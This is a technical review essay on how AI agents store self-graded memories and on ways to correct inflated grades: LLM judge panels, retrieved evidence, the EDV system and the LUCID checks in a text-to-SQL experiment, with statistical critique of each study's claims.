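Self-consistency demoted 81 trusted memories, four of them correct. Of the 63 that stayed trusted, 11 (17%) were correct. Retrieved evidence demoted 123 trusted memories, all of them wrong. Of the 21 that stayed trusted, 15 (71%) were correct. But there were only 15 correct memories to demote, so demoting none of them is compatible with a true rate of demoting correct memories of up to about 18%.

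Retrieved evidence had a large advantage on this task because a document that shows an answer is wrong usually contains the right one. This made the check close to consulting an answer key. An agent with access to such documents could also have read them before answering. The result is therefore strong evidence for looking things up, but weaker evidence that any outside check would work as well. The check would have less evidence to use when no document states the answer, as with many of the billing agent's questions about a particular account.

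### Why rescaling the scores cannot sort the memories

The lemma described earlier shows that adjusting scores alone cannot separate memories with equal scores. Subtracting a constant from overly generous self-grades, or fitting a curve that turns each grade into a realistic probability, would therefore treat the 15 correct and 129 wrong trusted memories in the Haiku store alike.

Asadolahi and colleagues tried several rules on a smaller set of 50 memories from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A perfect ranking would have put four correct memories in the top ten, so the set apparently contained only four. Ranking by self-grade put none of them in the top ten. Subtracting the mean, changing the scale and squashing the scores did not change this ranking.

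Two curves fitted to the true labels did change the ranking measures, though not by much. One, a logistic curve, moved the rank correlation with truth from −0.08 to +0.08. The other ranking measure also changed to the value a reversed order would give, so the curve seems to have simply reversed the ranking. With only four correct memories, neither order means much.

Rescaling can still make the agent less likely to copy a wrong answer. If a labelled sample shows that only 10% of trusted memories are correct, the designer can tell the agent to treat success marks as weak evidence. The agent still couldn't tell which of the 144 memories were correct, so the 15 correct ones would lose as much influence as the wrong ones.

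### What the proof about independent errors establishes

In their abstract, Asadolahi and colleagues go further than the table does. They define the Error-Independence Assumption, under which a check must track truth and its errors must not follow the original bias, and they say that they prove it to be a necessary condition for correcting inflation. The proof concerns a correction that moves each stored score part of the way towards the second judge's score:

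Q′ = Q − α(Q − V), with α between 0 and 1.

Subtracting U from both sides gives the bias that remains, b′ = (1 − α)b + αν. The next step splits the second judge's error into a part that follows the original bias and a remainder:

ν = βb + η, where β = Cov(ν, b)/Var(b) and η is uncorrelated with b.

The slope β shows how far the second judge repeats the first. With β = 0.3, if the first judge overrates one memory by a point more than another, the second judge overrates it by 0.3 more on average. Substituting for ν gives b′ = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αη, and therefore

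Var(b′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η).

If β is 1 or more, the factor in front of Var(b) is at least 1 for any α, so the correction cannot reduce the variance. The proof rules out only this case. If β is below 1, a small enough correction always reduces the variance, even if the second judge repeats much of the original bias. This is because, for α near zero, the first term falls by about 2α(1 − β)Var(b), while the noise that the second judge adds grows only with α².

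None of the tested judges came close to β = 1. The slope β equals the correlation between the two errors multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. On the reconstructed counts, the original bias has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The error of a judge that scores from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1, so the ratio is at most about 2. The highest correlation in the table is 0.36, so the slope is at most about 0.72.

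If GPT-5.4's errors varied as much as those of the self-grades, averaging the two scores (α = 0.5) would leave (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.31)/4, or about 66%, of the original error variance. A judge that fails the Error-Independence Assumption by the researchers' own measure could therefore still remove about a third of the variance, so the assumption isn't necessary in the ordinary sense of the word.

What the algebra does support is a claim about degree. With the best choice of α, the reduction in variance is

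(1 − β)² Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η)).

For β below 1, this grows as β approaches zero and as the judge's remaining error shrinks. To use the formula, an operator must know both quantities, which requires a sample of memories with true outcomes. Without that sample, the operator could set α too high and do harm with a judge that would have helped at a smaller α.

The variance of the bias is also an odd target for a memory system. If a second judge gave every memory its true score plus half a point, its bias would have no variance. Replacing the stored scores with this judge's scores would therefore count as a perfect correction, even though every score would be 0.5 too high. Cutting every stored score in the Haiku store by 90% lowers the variance of the bias by about 81%, because nearly all the memories are wrong and should score near zero. But the memories stay in the same order,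 so an agent that takes the top-ranked ones will retrieve exactly what it retrieved before.

The researchers also tested whether their criterion could predict which check would help most. They used two of the three runs to choose a check, then measured its effect on the third. Each time, retrieved evidence was the only check that met the criterion, and it gave the largest improvement. This suggests the result is stable, but the test covers only one successful check and three samples of the same kind of question, so it can't show how well the criterion would choose among several decent checks.

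Their explanation of why retrieved evidence works is more general and more persuasive than the claim that it is necessary. A self-grade depends on the beliefs that produced the answer. If a check relies on a source that is independent of those beliefs, given the true outcome, its errors will not systematically fall on the memories that the model overrated. A second model is unlikely to be that independent, because it probably learned from much of the same text. Documents can fail in the same way if they repeat a popular myth that the model also learned.

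### Panels of judges

A common response to an unreliable judge is to add more judges. This works well if their errors are independent, since three judges will then rarely all pass the same wrong answer. In the fact experiment, the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, and averaging all three judges was no better than using GPT-5.4 alone.

Asadolahi and colleagues report that when the three judges agreed, they were correct only 21% of the time. This probably refers to memories that all three passed. If so, a unanimous pass raised the odds that a memory was correct nearly fivefold, since only about 5% of all the memories were correct. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, evidence of the same strength would raise the figure to about 92%. Still, a unanimous pass from these judges was much weaker evidence than one from three independent judges would have been.

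A larger experiment suggests that the overlap isn't peculiar to this memory store. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label served as the truth. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

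k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. However many similar judges one adds, the number cannot pass 1/φ, or about 2.6. By the same formula, the two strongest judges in the fact experiment were worth about 1.2.

If the nine judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. The panel's actual accuracy was 72.0%, and its best single member reached 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

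Using models from different companies helped little. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, and the highest error correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between real panels and panels whose judges make independent errors.

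Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5. The number depends on the panel and the task, and neither experiment involved stored memories.

For a memory store, false passes matter more than errors in general. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured them directly, using true claims from a fact-checking dataset and false versions made by changing a number or a name. Three small open models judged the claims without references. Across pairs of judges, the average correlation between false passes was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three judges passed the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent,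 by a factor of 3.1 for altered numbers and 18 for altered names.

A large multiple can still mean a low rate. If each of three independent judges passed 10% of false claims, all three would pass the same false claim 0.1% of the time, and 18 times that is 1.8%. But these false claims look safest because every judge approved them, and an operator who sends only disputed memories to a person will miss them.

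When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, the models no longer unanimously accepted any false claims. This is a best case, because the reference always contained the relevant evidence. With references from a simple keyword search, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than it had without references, but it also accepted fewer true ones. In a store like the Haiku one, where only 15 of the 144 trusted memories were correct, rejecting even a few correct memories would lose a large share of them.

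### Separate agents that execute, distil and verify

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about second opinions. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, they present EDV (Execute–Distill–Verify), a system designed to prevent what they call the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes a mistake and then stores a lesson that endorses it. In their example, a company's rules don't allow customers to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate. The agent tries it anyway, and the payment fails. It concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again.

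EDV divides the work among three models and never gives them the correct answer. Two of them each attempt the task twice, without seeing the other's work. The third compares all four attempts and proposes one to three lessons. The first two then separately check each lesson against the attempts, the tool results and the company's rules, and the system stores the lesson only if both approve.

Three annotators inspected lessons from retail customer-service tasks in which at least one attempt had failed, without knowing which system had produced each lesson. They found the trap in 22% of lessons from an agent that only reflected on its own attempt, 16% from ReasoningBank, 11% from the version of ReasoningBank that compares several attempts, and 5% from EDV. Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of lessons behind each percentage, so it is hard to say how much of the difference could be chance.

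They also tested the review step by itself, measuring its sensitivity and leniency on a fixed pool of proposed lessons that people had labelled correct or incorrect.

| Who must approve a lesson | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons passed | Wrong among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Reviewer A | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Reviewer B | 88% | 32% | 8.3% |
| Both | 82% | 12% | 3.5% |

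If the two reviewers made independent mistakes, they would both pass 0.40 × 0.32, or 12.8%, of the wrong lessons. They both passed 12%. Their false passes therefore show no sign of the overlap that Zhou and Lin found, and requiring both approvals worked about as well as it would have with independent judges. But the evidence is thin, because these percentages fit a pool as small as 125 lessons, 25 of them wrong, in which case the 12% would be three lessons.

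A plausible explanation is that the judges had different information to read. The GPT judges in the fact experiment had to rely on what they remembered, as did the small models before they received references. EDV's reviewers could read the company's rules and the record of four attempts. A reviewer who can read that certificates aren't valid for reservation changes doesn't need to know it already. In the billing case, reviewers with the credit rules could catch the false promise of an automatic credit, but a panel without those rules might agree that the promise sounds normal.

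EDV's lessons also improved results on tasks that weren't used to build the memory. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks governed by company rules, a single agent succeeded in 76.4% of held-out tasks without memory, 77.9% with ReasoningBank, 81.1% with the version that compares attempts, and 85.1% with EDV. As in the ReasoningBank tests, the benchmark scored success without the judges.

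Most of that improvement seems to come from the steps before the review. On retail tasks the system had already seen, the agent succeeded 82.2% of the time without memory, 87.1% with EDV's lessons before review and 88.6% with the reviewed ones. Adding two reviewers to the multi-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised its success rate only from 86.0% to 86.4%. When one model filled all of EDV's roles, the success rate was between 86.6% and 87.1%, depending on the model. These differences of a point or two are reported without error margins, but they suggest that comparing several attempts helped more than the final vote.

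A further test shows why even a few bad lessons deserve attention. The researchers selected held-out cases in which the agent had retrieved a lesson with a confirmed trap, and ran them 60 times under each of three conditions. With the bad lesson, the agent repeated the mistake in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. Without the lesson, it repeated the mistake in 30% and completed the task in 55%. With a corrected lesson, the figures were 20% and 65%. Because the other retrieved lessons stayed the same, the bad advice probably caused much of the harm, at least in these cases.

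Zhu and colleagues froze the memory before testing, so their results don't cover an agent that keeps learning while it works. While building the memory, the system also gave the reviewers earlier lessons in the same part of the prompt as the company's rules. If both reviewers had approved a wrong lesson, they could later mistake it for a rule and approve a similar error.

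## A database-query agent over 1,534 questions: do stored grades cause new errors?

The fact experiments measured how wrong a store of self-graded memories can be, but no agent then used that store. To test whether inflated grades cause new mistakes, Asadolahi and colleagues built an agent that writes database queries and let it learn from its own grades over 1,534 questions. When they ran the same agent with some of the grades corrected, its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher. They also fitted a mathematical model of how wrong memories cause new errors, but the evidence for that model is much weaker.

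### The agent and its memory

The questions come from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A query counts as correct if it returns the same results as a reference query.

The agent follows the simpler variant of Memento. For each new question, it retrieves the four past episodes with the most similar questions. A planner reads these episodes with their success or failure marks and writes a plan, and an executor turns the plan into a single query. The same model grades the query as right or wrong without seeing the reference, and the agent stores the episode whatever the grade. It never deletes episodes, so the store holds all 1,534 by the end of a run.

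The grader passed 90% of the correct queries, but also 76% of the wrong ones. Wrong SQL can easily look right. Suppose a user asks how many accounts Prague customers closed in 1996, but the query filters on the date each account was opened. The query runs without an error and returns a believable number, so the grader may well pass it.

### How a success mark gives a wrong episode more influence

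This agent doesn't rank memories by score, so marking the Prague episode as a success changes only how the planner uses it, not how often the agent retrieves it.

Marking a wrong episode as a success multiplies its influence by the ratio of the agent's trust in successes to its trust in failures, which Asadolahi and colleagues write as τ(1)/τ(0). For example, suppose the planner copies the date filter from a similar episode 60% of the time if the episode is marked as a success and 20% of the time if it is marked as a failure. The planner is then three times as likely to copy the wrong filter when it answers a question about accounts closed in Brno. The grader would probably pass the Brno query too, leaving two wrong examples for the planner to copy from on the next similar question.

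The result holds for any agent that trusts successes more than failures, so it is close to true by definition. The researchers did not directly measure the ratio τ(1)/τ(0), so its size remains an open question. As evidence that it exceeds 1, they report that the agent erred more often when more of its retrieved episodes were wrong and marked as successes. But a planner that ignored the marks and copied every precedent equally could produce the same pattern. A better test would compare wrong episodes marked as successes with wrong episodes marked as failures. The grader marked 24% of the wrong queries as failures, so the released records should contain enough of both.

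### A model of the feedback

The feedback model has two parts. The first describes how memory affects the agent. If p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, the agent's error rate is

e(p) = e₀ + κp.

Here e₀ is the error rate when every trusted memory is right, and κ is how much the error rate would rise if they were all wrong.

The second part describes how the agent's errors affect memory. With leniency L and sensitivity S, the share of newly trusted episodes that are wrong is

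q(p) = e(p)L / (e(p)L + (1 − e(p))S).

This is the formula from the first section, except that the error rate now depends on the memory. The store settles when new episodes are wrong as often as the ones it already holds, so that q(p) = p. Substituting e₀ + κp for e(p) and multiplying out gives

κ(L − S)p² + (e₀(L − S) + S − κL)p − e₀L = 0.

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated all four values from the agent's records: κ = 0.38, L = 0.76, S = 0.90 and e₀ = 0.32. The equation becomes −0.0532p² + 0.5664p − 0.2432 = 0, and its only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 0.45. In the actual store, 42% of trusted memories were wrong. Setting κ to zero, which removes the feedback, gives p = 0.28. The researchers conclude that feedback made the share of trusted memories that were wrong about 1.6 times what it would have been from the grader's leniency alone.

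They also derive a condition for the store to stay near this level after a disturbance. The slope of q at the solution must be below 1:

κLS / (e*(L − S) + S)² < 1, where e* is the error rate at the solution.

With the measured values, the slope is also about 0.38. If chance raised the wrong share 10 points above 45%, the next episodes to enter the trusted store would be wrong only about 4 points more often than usual, and the share would fall back toward 45%. "Stable" therefore means only that the wrong share stays near 45% instead of climbing to 100%, which still leaves nearly half of the trusted episodes wrong.

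A large enough κ would remove this limit. With the same L, S and e₀, the share of wrong entries in the modeled store rises to 100% once κ reaches 0.68. At that value, e₀ + κ = 1, so an agent whose trusted precedents were all wrong would fail every time.

### Why the match does not show compounding

0.28 is a poor baseline for a store without feedback because it assumes that the agent would err on 32% of questions, whereas the same agent with no memory erred on 47.6%. If the same grader had marked that agent's episodes, wrong answers that it passed would have made up 0.476 × 0.76 = 36.2% of all episodes, and correct answers that it passed would have made up 0.524 × 0.90 = 47.2%. The wrong share of trusted memories would then have been 36.2/83.4, or 43%. This estimate involves no feedback, because the agent never reads its memory, yet it is slightly closer to the observed 42% than the feedback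 model's 45% is.

The agent that used its self-graded memory erred on 46.0% of questions. Putting this error rate into the same formula gives a wrong share of 42%, exactly as observed. The two must match because L, S and the error rate determine the wrong share whatever caused the errors, so the observed share can't show whether bad memories caused any of them.

The model also uses two different measures of corruption. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated κ from the share of all retrieved episodes that were wrong and marked as successes, which averaged 0.34. But p is the share of trusted episodes that were wrong, which was 0.42. Using the first measure throughout gives e = e₀ + κeL, because eL is the share of all episodes that are both wrong and trusted. The error rate is then 0.32/(1 − 0.38 × 0.76), or 45%, and 41% of trusted episodes are wrong.

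The corrected model fits better, but this was almost guaranteed because a least-squares line always passes through the average of the data it was fitted to. At the average exposure of 0.34, the line gives an error rate of 0.32 + 0.38 × 0.34 = 45%, which is the agent's average error rate up to rounding. The line would match that average even if κ reflected nothing about the effect of memory.

### Whether bad precedents cause the slope

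The case for feedback therefore depends on whether κ measures a causal effect. The agent erred on 32% of questions when none of the four retrieved episodes was a trusted mistake and on 61% when all four were. BIRD labels its questions as simple, moderate or challenging, and the slope was positive within each group (0.32, 0.40 and 0.34). Asadolahi and colleagues take this to rule out the explanation that the agent both retrieves worse memories and makes more errors on hard questions.

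But three broad difficulty groups can't account for everything that makes similar questions hard. Two moderate questions about the same badly documented table may share a difficulty that other moderate questions lack. Since the agent retrieves by similarity, past failures on such a table would predict a new failure even if the planner ignored its memory.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose memory has no influence and there are two equally common kinds of question. The agent errs on 27% of one kind and 65% of the other, and always retrieves four episodes of the same kind as the new question. With a leniency of 0.76, a fitted line would have a slope of 0.38 and an intercept of 0.33. The agent would err on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved episodes was a trusted mistake and on 64% when all four were. These figures are close to the published ones. The two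 error rates were chosen to produce that match, so the example doesn't rule out an effect of memory, but it does show that a similar slope could arise without one.

Some of the shared difficulty may come from mistakes in BIRD itself. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024) found errors in the question or reference query in 52 of the 106 items it examined about a financial database, but in only 3 of 20 about superheroes. In an example from *SALUS* (2026), a question asks for the accounts of all clients who meet certain conditions, but the reference query returns only one of several that qualify. BIRD would count a correct query as wrong, and the grader would be right to pass it. If similar questions have similar faults, BIRD will record a cluster of trusted mistakes where the agent made none.

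Faulty references also affect the estimate of leniency. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a cleaned version of BIRD questions that corrects 16.1% of the reference queries. If 10 percentage points of the agent's 46% error rate came from queries that were actually correct, and the grader passed 90% of those, the grader's true leniency would be 72%, and 31% of trusted memories would be wrong instead of 42%. Wrong queries that happen to match wrong references would offset part of this correction.

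The researchers also tested retrieval depth. They kept the agent's answers but recalculated its exposure to trusted mistakes as if it had retrieved one, two or eight episodes instead of four. The slope was 0.15 with one episode, 0.22 with two, 0.38 with four and 0.44 with eight. They take the increase to mean that deeper retrieval makes a corrupted store more harmful. However, the agent read only four episodes, so the fifth to eighth could not have affected its answers. If the episodes it read were the whole cause, adding four unread ones should leave the slope about the same. The rise from 0.38 to 0.44 is small enough to be chance, but shared difficulty would also produce a rise, because failures on eight similar questions indicate difficulty better than failures on four.

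The intercept looks implausible as a causal estimate too. It implies that with a clean memory the agent would be right 68% of the time, 15.6 points more often than without memory. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this. It gave older models the same number of BIRD questions one at a time, told each model whether its query was correct, and stored only the correct queries. GPT-4o's accuracy rose 8.2 points, from 34.4% to 42.6%, and three weaker models gained 5.7 points on average.

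If clean memory helped Asadolahi and colleagues' agent as much as it helped GPT-4o, its error rate would fall from 47.6% to 39.4%. With self-graded memory, the actual rate was 46.0%, which is 6.6 points higher. Dividing that difference by the average exposure of 0.34 gives a κ of about 0.19, half the published value. This estimate is rough because it uses the gain from a different model with a different prompt. It suggests that wrong precedents cause some errors, but fewer than the fitted slope implies.

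The researchers can check this directly with data they already have. The agent without memory answered the same questions, and the store could not have influenced it. If its errors also rise with the number of trusted mistakes the agent with memory retrieved, that part of the slope comes from question difficulty, and only the remainder could be an effect of memory.

### LUCID changes the grades and leaves the rest alone

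Asadolahi and colleagues obtained better evidence by intervening. Their method, LUCID, lowers an episode's stored score from 1 to 0 if any of three checks suggests that the query is wrong:

- The query crashes, runs for more than 30 seconds, or gives different results when the software runs it twice.
- It returns nothing, or only missing values, although the question expects an answer.
- It filters on a name or similar text that doesn't appear in the question.

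The last check looks for values copied from memory. If the Brno query still filters on "Prague", the agent probably copied the city from the earlier episode. The check can also flag good queries, such as one that filters on "California" when the question says "the Golden State".

LUCID doesn't change the stored query or retry the question. A flagged episode can still be among the four the agent retrieves, but it now reaches the planner with a failure mark. In each run, both memory agents received the questions in the same random order, called a seed. The table gives the percentage of correct queries.

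| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| LUCID | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |
| Gain from LUCID over self-graded memory | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 95% interval for that gain | 0.2 to 3.6 | 2.1 to 5.6 | not reported |

This comparison avoids the problem of shared difficulty because both agents faced the same questions in the same order, with the same model, prompts and retrieval method. At first, only the stored scores differed, although the two stores diverged as the agents began to write different queries. The comparison is the paper's best evidence that wrong success marks cause new errors.

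Even so, the agent did slightly better with its uncorrected memory than with none, by 1.4 points in one run and 1.8 in the other. The researchers don't report intervals for these differences. If the margin is about 1.7 points either way, as it is for LUCID, each gain is close to the limit of what one run can detect. Both gains are also measured against the same no-memory result, so they aren't fully independent. The safest conclusion is that a store in which 42% of the success marks were wrong did no visible net harm and probably helped a little. This fits with ReasoningBank's gains from imperfect self-judgement, since right precedents can help more than wrong ones hurt.

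### How precise a check must be

Like the "file not found" message in the shell tasks, LUCID's checks don't need the correct answer. They depend more on how the query behaves than on the model's own judgment, so their errors should be less correlated with the self-grade's. The researchers measured this independence for the fact memories but only argue for it with the database queries.

What they did measure on BIRD is precision, the share of flagged episodes that are really wrong. Call it ρ. Suppose that demoting a wrong episode brings an average gain g and demoting a right one causes an average loss h. The expected effect of a flag is ρg − (1 − ρ)h, which is positive if

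ρ > h/(g + h).

If g and h are equal, a check breaks even at a precision of 0.5. Random flags would fall just short, at about 0.46, because about 46% of stored episodes were wrong. LUCID's precision was 0.93 in each of the two runs, and 0.90 (95% interval 0.875 to 0.920) over 649 flags with a third store included. At a precision of 0.90, the checks demote nine wrong episodes for every right one, so they help unless losing a right precedent does more than nine times as much harm as removing a wrong one does good.

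Asadolahi and colleagues use 0.5 as the threshold, which assumes that g and h are equal, but they measured neither. Having a right precedent may help more than avoiding a wrong one, especially for a rare kind of question with only one good stored example. If h is three times g, the threshold rises to 0.75. LUCID is well above this, but a weaker check might not be.

The threshold doesn't depend on recall, the share of wrong episodes that the checks catch. LUCID's recall was low because most wrong queries run normally and return a plausible result. The query with the wrong date column, for example, would pass all three checks. Low recall makes the gain smaller but doesn't turn it into a loss.

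The number of flags also allows a rough check on κ. If the three stores were equally large, LUCID demoted about 195 wrong episodes in each, or 12.7% of all episodes. With κ = 0.38, this would raise accuracy by about 4.8 points, but the observed gain was 2.9 points. That gain implies a κ of about 0.23, or somewhat more if the self-grader had already failed some of the flagged episodes. This is closer to the GPT-4o-based estimate of 0.19 than to the fitted slope.

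Other agents could use similar checks. The researchers suggest testing whether code compiles, whether the units in a calculation agree, and whether a research agent's citations exist and support its claims. Another option is to rephrase a question without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes. For the billing agent in the first section, software could check whether a credit is scheduled on the customer's account. If the agent promised an automatic credit and none is scheduled, the promise is probably false. The software could flag it without access to the credit rules.

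### What the gain leaves unexplained

Two runs are too few to estimate well how much the gain varies from run to run. The intervals in the table reflect the number of questions within a run, but not the chance that a different question order or a different early mistake would make the memory develop differently. Treating 1.9 and 3.9 as two measurements of the same gain gives a 95% interval from about −10 to +16 points, which is too wide to be useful.

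Memory agents' results can vary widely from run to run. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory three times each on several sets of web tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the results varied more between runs than those of an agent without memory. On 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst ReasoningBank runs differed by 7.8 points, compared with 4.4 points without memory. These task sets are much smaller than BIRD's 1,534 questions, so chance affects their results more.

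Task order also mattered. On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points over no memory in the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant. It lost 4.5 points in shuffled orders. Ye and colleagues gave the agents true outcomes instead of an LLM judge's scores, so judge leniency can't explain the loss. Some of the harm came from advice that sounded sensible but didn't fit the task, such as using a programming interface when the agent had only a browser. Correcting a memory's grades would not remove this kind of error.

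The main BIRD comparison also lacks an agent whose episodes carry true labels, which would show how much the inflated grades lowered accuracy in total and how much of that loss LUCID recovered. *StreamBench* again provides a rough comparison. When Wu and colleagues stored every episode with its true label, the average accuracy of the three weaker models rose from 29.6% to 32.0%. It reached 35.3% when they stored only the correct episodes. So keeping failures in memory seems to have made these models less accurate than leaving them out, even when the labels were right. If that is also true of newer models, deleting flagged episodes might work better than relabelling them.

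LUCID gained 4.5 points in total over no memory, more than the 2.4 points that perfect labels added in the comparable version of *StreamBench*. Newer models may make better use of failure marks. The flags come from running the query, so a failure mark means that a similar approach crashed or found nothing. That information might also help the planner, even if the original grades were not inflated overall.

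Two further versions of the agent would help separate these explanations. The first would show the planner each check's result but leave the stored grade at 1. If accuracy rose as much as it did with LUCID, the execution evidence would be enough by itself. The second would use true labels to demote the same number of wrong queries, chosen from those that pass all three checks. This would test whether inflation also does harm when the checks miss the mistake, as they do for most of the wrong queries.

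A simpler use of the same evidence is to have the agent try to repair a query before replying if software detects that it crashed. *MEM-SQL* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each new query with a trial run, attempts a repair if the check fails, and takes its precedents only from verified queries. On the paper's own benchmark, average accuracy over six models was 37.1% without memory and 50.0% with the system. The benchmark's questions were written to reuse parts of the stored queries, which favours memory, and the store did not change during the test. An agent with a repair step would store fewer crashed queries, so LUCID would have less to correct and its gain might shrink.

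The BIRD agent was also fairly weak, and Asadolahi and colleagues don't name the model behind it. Wang and colleagues cite a system that reaches 83.4% on BIRD's separate test set. With a grader of the same leniency and sensitivity, an agent that erred on only 17% of questions would have about 15% of its trusted memories wrong, leaving less inflation to remove.

No independent replication of the BIRD experiment seems to have appeared. The missing comparison with true labels would take little compute because it needs no grader. With one planner call and one executor call per question, it would take about 3,000 model calls for each order of the questions.

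## What later tasks inherit from a wrongly scored episode

In the BIRD experiment, correcting some wrong success marks raised an agent's accuracy, but the comparison measured only the total effect. A wrongly scored episode can affect later work when the agent copies the stored answer, when a model turns the episode into a lesson, or when a developer uses the score to train the model itself. A false pass (a failed episode that the judge accepts) adds a bad precedent to memory, and a false failure (a successful episode that it rejects) takes a good one away.

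### Copying the stored answer

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied copying in three agents whose memories grew as they worked. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified types of attack in network traffic. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and each attempted between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. Before every task, the agent retrieved one to four past episodes to use as examples.

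The researchers started with a memory of 100 or 180 episodes and varied the rule for adding new ones. Under the strictest rule, they compared each output with the reference answer and added only true successes. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Episodes added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
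| Those an LLM judge passed | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| True successes only | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The network-attack results differ too little to mean much, since the standard error of a difference there is about 2 points. On the other two kinds of task, storing everything clearly hurt performance, and storing only true successes clearly improved it.

On patient records, the memory grew from 100 episodes to 1,881 with the judge scoring, so the judge passed about 1,781. But the agent answered only about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly. Even if the judge passed every correct answer, at least 58% of the episodes it added were wrong, and its leniency was at least 0.63. The agent was still nearly twice as accurate as it was with the fixed memory. As with the BIRD agent, right precedents seem to have helped more than wrong ones hurt.

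The driving agent did worse when it added the episodes the judge selected than when it added none. Its starting memory held true paths, and it retrieved only one episode per task, so an inexact path that the judge approved could displace a true one. The patient-records agent retrieved four episodes, so it had a better chance of seeing a right one alongside the wrong ones.

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to a tendency they call experience-following. The more a retrieved task resembles the new one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. This correlation alone doesn't prove that the agent copies, because similar tasks often have similar answers. In a better test with the driving agent, they retrieved the same episodes for each task but replaced the stored paths with the true ones, and the agent did better immediately. Only the stored paths differed, so they must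 have caused the worse performance.

The gap also widened during the run when the agent stored everything or relied on the judge. It would widen somewhat even if errors didn't compound, because the agent's own paths gradually outnumber the 180 true ones it started with. When only true successes entered the memory, the gap closed, and by the end the agent did better with its own successful paths than with the true ones.

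### Deleting episodes on a judge's word

A judge's errors can do further harm when its scores decide which episodes to delete. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that removes an episode if the agent has retrieved it often enough and the tasks that used it have scored poorly on average. With true outcomes as the scores, the rule improved all three agents, raising accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the LLM judge's scores, it lowered accuracy on the same tasks from 60.7% to 53.1% and on driving from 37.0% to 34.0%. The researchers attribute the losses to the judge's scores, which sometimes caused the rule to delete useful examples.

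The memory sizes also point to drift, since the judge's pass rate rose with deletion while true accuracy fell by 7.6 points. Without deletion, the judge passed 983 of the 1,200 network-attack episodes. With deletion, it passed at least 1,015, because the memory still held that many after the removals. Drift would happen if the deletion rule kept examples that led to answers the judge passes, whether or not those answers were right. This is a single result reported without an error margin, but the fall in accuracy is nearly four standard errors.

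Deleting rarely used episodes is less risky because it requires no judgment of quality. It shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

### Raw episodes and stored lessons

A copied answer affects only tasks similar enough to retrieve it, but a lesson can affect many more because it is meant to be general. A wrong lesson might also return after it is deleted, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls "error reproduction". Suppose the billing agent concludes from the March episode that the company credits old charges automatically. The agent follows this rule in April and stores its replies. If someone deletes the rule in May, the April replies remain, and a model that summarises them may write the same rule again.

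One study compared ways of storing experience on text-based household, shopping and science tasks. Three open models learned over ten rounds of 50 training tasks and were then tested on other tasks with the memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the success rate was about 41% without memory, 53.5% with raw episodes, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both. Adding episodes to the lessons hardly helped, perhaps because the agent still read the lessons.

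The best design, at 59.9%, kept only episodes and past results. For each new task, the agent could write guidance from similar episodes, but it discarded that guidance afterward. A narrower comparison shows how much the discarding mattered. The agent wrote guidance for the current task in both versions but saved it for later in only one.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
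| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Saving the guidance hurt performance every time, most of all for the weaker model. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout did slightly worse with saved guidance than with no memory (29.3%).

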